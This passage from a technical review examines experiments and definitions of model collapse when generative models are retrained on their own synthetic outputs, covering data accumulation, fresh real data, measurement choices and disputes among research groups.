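Kernel density estimates whose bumps keep a fixed width are a partial exception. Their log loss diverges, but Kazdan and colleagues call the rate "so glacial that it doesn't pose a practical concern". As an illustration, suppose that data accumulate, the real data have variance 1 and the bumps have variance 0.09. Each synthetic point is an existing point plus fresh noise, so a new batch has 0.09 more variance than the pool and raises the pool's variance by $0.09/t$ in generation $t$. The total increase grows only as $\log t$, and it makes the model too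 wide rather than too narrow. If we treat the model as a Gaussian of the resulting width, its excess risk is about 0.03 nats at generation 100 and 0.13 at generation one million.

In the third workflow, data accumulate but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size, as a developer with limited computing power might do. Kazdan and colleagues saw "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation". Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, report that test loss appears to stabilise in the same workflow. Over a short chain of generations, a curve that rises ever more slowly fits both descriptions. In the calculation given earlier for training on subsets, the error for a Gaussian mean levels off at 2.93 times the first model's error, which fits the second description better.

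### When fresh real data keep arriving

Wang and colleagues tested mixing real and synthetic data with a diffusion model on MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each generation trained on 300 pictures, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were fresh and real. FID fell steadily in every chain with some real pictures, and the chain with none collapsed. The experiment ran for 300 generations according to the main text and 200 according to the appendix. The chain with only real data could have run for at most 200, because they drew the real pictures without replacement and $200 \times 300$ uses up all 60,000.

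The improvement in FID is weaker evidence about drift than it seems, because each model continued from its predecessor's parameters. With 25% real data, the final model had learned from 15,000 different real digits. FID would probably have fallen without the synthetic digits too, perhaps faster. A comparison with a chain trained only on the same real digits would have shown how much harm the synthetic ones did.

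Their text experiment has the same gap but uses better measures. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of 50 generations used about a million tokens, of which 0%, 10% or 100% were real.

| Real share | Held-out perplexity | Entropy of predictions | Variety of generated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | steadily worse | falls substantially | falls almost to zero |
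| 10% | keeps improving | stable | largely preserved |
| 100% | keeps improving | stable | largely preserved |

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and for a well-calibrated model the average entropy equals the average log loss. In the first row, log loss on real text rose while entropy fell, so the model became more confident and more often wrong, as a Gaussian model does when it loses its spread.

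Sampling error from finite samples was one cause, and the decoding method was another. Wang and colleagues generated text with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, here up to 5% of the probability. If it excluded the full 5% every time, even a perfect model could generate only 0.6% of real 100-token passages. As with beam search, held-out perplexity does not account for this exclusion. If it were computed from the truncated distribution used to generate the next training set, it would be infinite, because some held-out tokens would have zero probability.

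The phrase count is also an imperfect measure. It is the proportion of distinct words, word pairs and word triples in the output, so a model that wrote random words would score very well.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, were less optimistic about fresh data. They tracked variety over 50 generations using the average edit distance between pairs of generated texts, which is the number of characters one has to change, insert or delete to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. More fresh data slowed the decline in variety but did not stop it, and they expect variety to reach zero eventually in every workflow they tried.

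We doubt the forecast that variety will fall to zero in the workflow with fresh data. If half of the training set is real text, a quarter of all pairs drawn from it are two real texts, and those pairs are as varied as ever. A model could reach zero variety only if it learned nothing from the real half. The forecast is more plausible when synthetic text is added to a fixed original dataset, because the real share then shrinks towards zero.

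Edit distance between outputs gives a lower bound on $W_1$, even though it doesn't compare the outputs with real text. If the texts have equal length and the ground distance is the adjusted edit distance, moving both members of a pair along the best transport plan changes the distance between them by at most $2W_1$ on average. So if two real texts are 0.8 apart on average and two generated ones are 0.5 apart, $W_1$ is at least half the difference, or 0.15.

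### Eight generations on CIFAR-10

Khelifa and colleagues retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 for eight generations, with real-data fractions from 0.1 to 0.9 and a pool of 50,000 synthetic pictures per generation. It is easy to misread their main curve, because it shows the FID between each model and the theoretical limit of the chain, not between the model and the real pictures. With α = 0.1 this FID fell from about 33 to about 5, so the model approached the distribution in which the theory says it will end up. A falling curve here is compatible with growing drift from the real data. (They can't sample from the limit itself, so they built a stand-in by adding the right amounts of noise to pictures from a model trained only on real data.)

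Khelifa and colleagues also measured fine detail in the pictures, as the energy at the highest spatial frequencies. By generation 8, the pictures had lost about half of this energy with α = 0.1 and less than 15% with α = 0.9. Early stopping can't be responsible, because it leaves noise on the pictures, which adds energy at these frequencies. They attribute the loss to errors in the trained sampler, which suggests that learning errors mattered more than early stopping for this kind of drift.

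The two results are hard to reconcile. In theory, the limit has more fine-scale energy than the real pictures, so the models with α = 0.1 ended up with less than half as much as the limit. Yet their FID from the limit was only about 5. Either the stand-in for the limit had also lost detail, or FID gives this kind of detail very little weight.

### One curve, two verdicts

Alemohammad and colleagues counted the StyleGAN2 curve as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it". Both agreed that FID had doubled and then levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the dispute to different definitions of collapse. The first group implicitly counted any increase in error, and the second counted only growth without limit.

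*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the first group, calls the degradation "mitigated" if the error levels off above that of the first model and "prevented" only if it ends no higher. By these definitions, the π²/6 theorems describe mitigation. According to the paper, nobody had yet prevented degradation in a closed loop, where the original dataset is the only information about the real distribution.

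The curve also cannot show whether the error grows without bound. An error that grows as $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1t$ is unbounded, but it more than doubles from generation 1 to generation 5 and then rises only another 28% by generation 10, which would look much like a plateau on a noisy chart.

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. The papers often left their definitions unstated, and some used several. The table lists the measurements that would detect collapse under each definition.

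| What counts as collapse | What would register it |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in population risk | Held-out loss, once someone has chosen a threshold |
| Any rise in population risk | Held-out loss, with both models scored on the same examples |
| Population risk that grows without limit | Held-out loss over many generations, plus a proof, since no finite chain can establish it |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero | The spread of the output. For a Gaussian, log loss also explodes, while $W_2$ levels off in a typical run |
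| A changed scaling law | Held-out loss of models trained on datasets of several sizes |
| Real clusters that vanish or blur together | $W_2$ if a lost cluster lies far from the rest, otherwise the loss on examples from each cluster |
| Loss of the real tail | Tail risk. Wasserstein distance may barely change |
| Output unlike any real data | $W_2$ if the strays lie far away, or precision. Log loss may barely change |

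The same training loop can count as model collapse under some definitions but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues classify linear regression with synthetic labels as collapsing under four of the eight definitions when new data replaces the old, and under two when data accumulates (any rise in risk, and a changed scaling law).

"Any rise" also has to be measured against a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues use training on real data alone, which could mean the first model's real data or a real dataset as large as the current training set. In the earlier example of a Gaussian mean with 10% fresh data, the error after 1,000 generations had improved to half the first model's but was 500 times that of a model trained on an equally large, entirely real dataset.

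We disagree with their claim that the OPT-125m results suggest no collapse in the sense of a lost tail. They cite the plateau in perplexity, but average perplexity is a poor test for a lost tail. Suppose the whole rise in perplexity at the low end of their range (12.5%, or 0.12 nats per token) came from the rarest 5% of tokens. The loss on those tokens would have risen by 2.4 nats, making each about eleven times less probable. The generated text also became more concentrated on text to which the first model already assigned high probability. This too points towards a lost tail, although beam search may account for part of the concentration.

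### Does anyone train by replacement?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on replacement, and that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They propose to weigh each study by how well it matches five trends at the leading developers:

- Computing power for training grows. Meta used about 2,000 processors for the first Llama model, 4,000 for the second and 16,000 for the third.
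- Datasets grow.
- The quality of the data improves, through better filters and better generators.
- Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.
- The share of real data falls, though perhaps not to zero.

The point about deletion is sound, but they overstate how much the early experiments relied on it. They list Shumailov et al., Alemohammad et al., Bertrand et al. and Briesch et al. among those who assumed deletion. However, Bertrand et al. kept every real image in their main experiments, Shumailov et al. ran a version with 10% real data, and the StyleGAN2 curve in the dispute comes from an experiment that accumulated data. Quality can therefore fall without replacement, though less dramatically.

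They also object to experiments in which each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, because as of 2025 they knew of no leading language model trained that way. They raise this point against Bertrand and colleagues, but it applies equally to the later tests by Wang and colleagues. The experiments are also far smaller than training in practice. The GPT-2 chain used a million tokens per generation, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion.

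Selecting data for quality may matter as much as accumulating it. People choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter what they collect. Experiments that retrain models on unfiltered outputs may therefore exaggerate the damage. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that retraining on synthetic data does not cause collapse if an external verifier, either a human or a better model, adds new information by checking the data. But a verifier that prefers typical outputs could speed up the loss of rare ones.

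Schaeffer and colleagues add that total collapse would take an extremely long time. For a table of frequencies under replacement, they say the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to $D \times H(P)$, where $D$ is the number of samples per generation and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the real distribution. This can't be right when there are many outcomes. With two samples per generation and 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the first sample almost always contains two different outcomes, and each later generation has an even chance of losing one of them. Collapse therefore takes about three generations on average, whereas $D \log 1000$ is about 14. A result from population genetics limits the expected time to roughly $2D$ generations, whatever the entropy. With a quadrillion tokens of text, that is still two quadrillion generations, so their conclusion holds.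 But total collapse is the wrong event to watch for, because rare outcomes start to disappear in the first generation.

Researchers on the other side have good reasons to count smaller losses. When a model plateaus, its developer pays for more data and computing power without getting a better model. According to Ott, the regression results show that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. Under the formula given earlier for strong model collapse, however, a 0.1% share leaves an error floor of only a millionth of the faulty labeller's excess risk, while a 20% share leaves 4%.

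Losing the tails of a distribution can do harm even if the average loss doesn't change. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, and note that the harm may fall mainly on marginalised groups, while invented facts would hurt search companies most. They also grant that caution may be justified, because large amounts of poor synthetic text on the web would be hard to clean up. Their reassuring findings about accumulating data concern only population risk. As far as they know, nobody has worked out how the other kinds of collapse depend on whether data accumulate. An easy first step would be to sort a held-out test set by the first model's loss and report the loss on the hardest 5% separately for every later generation.
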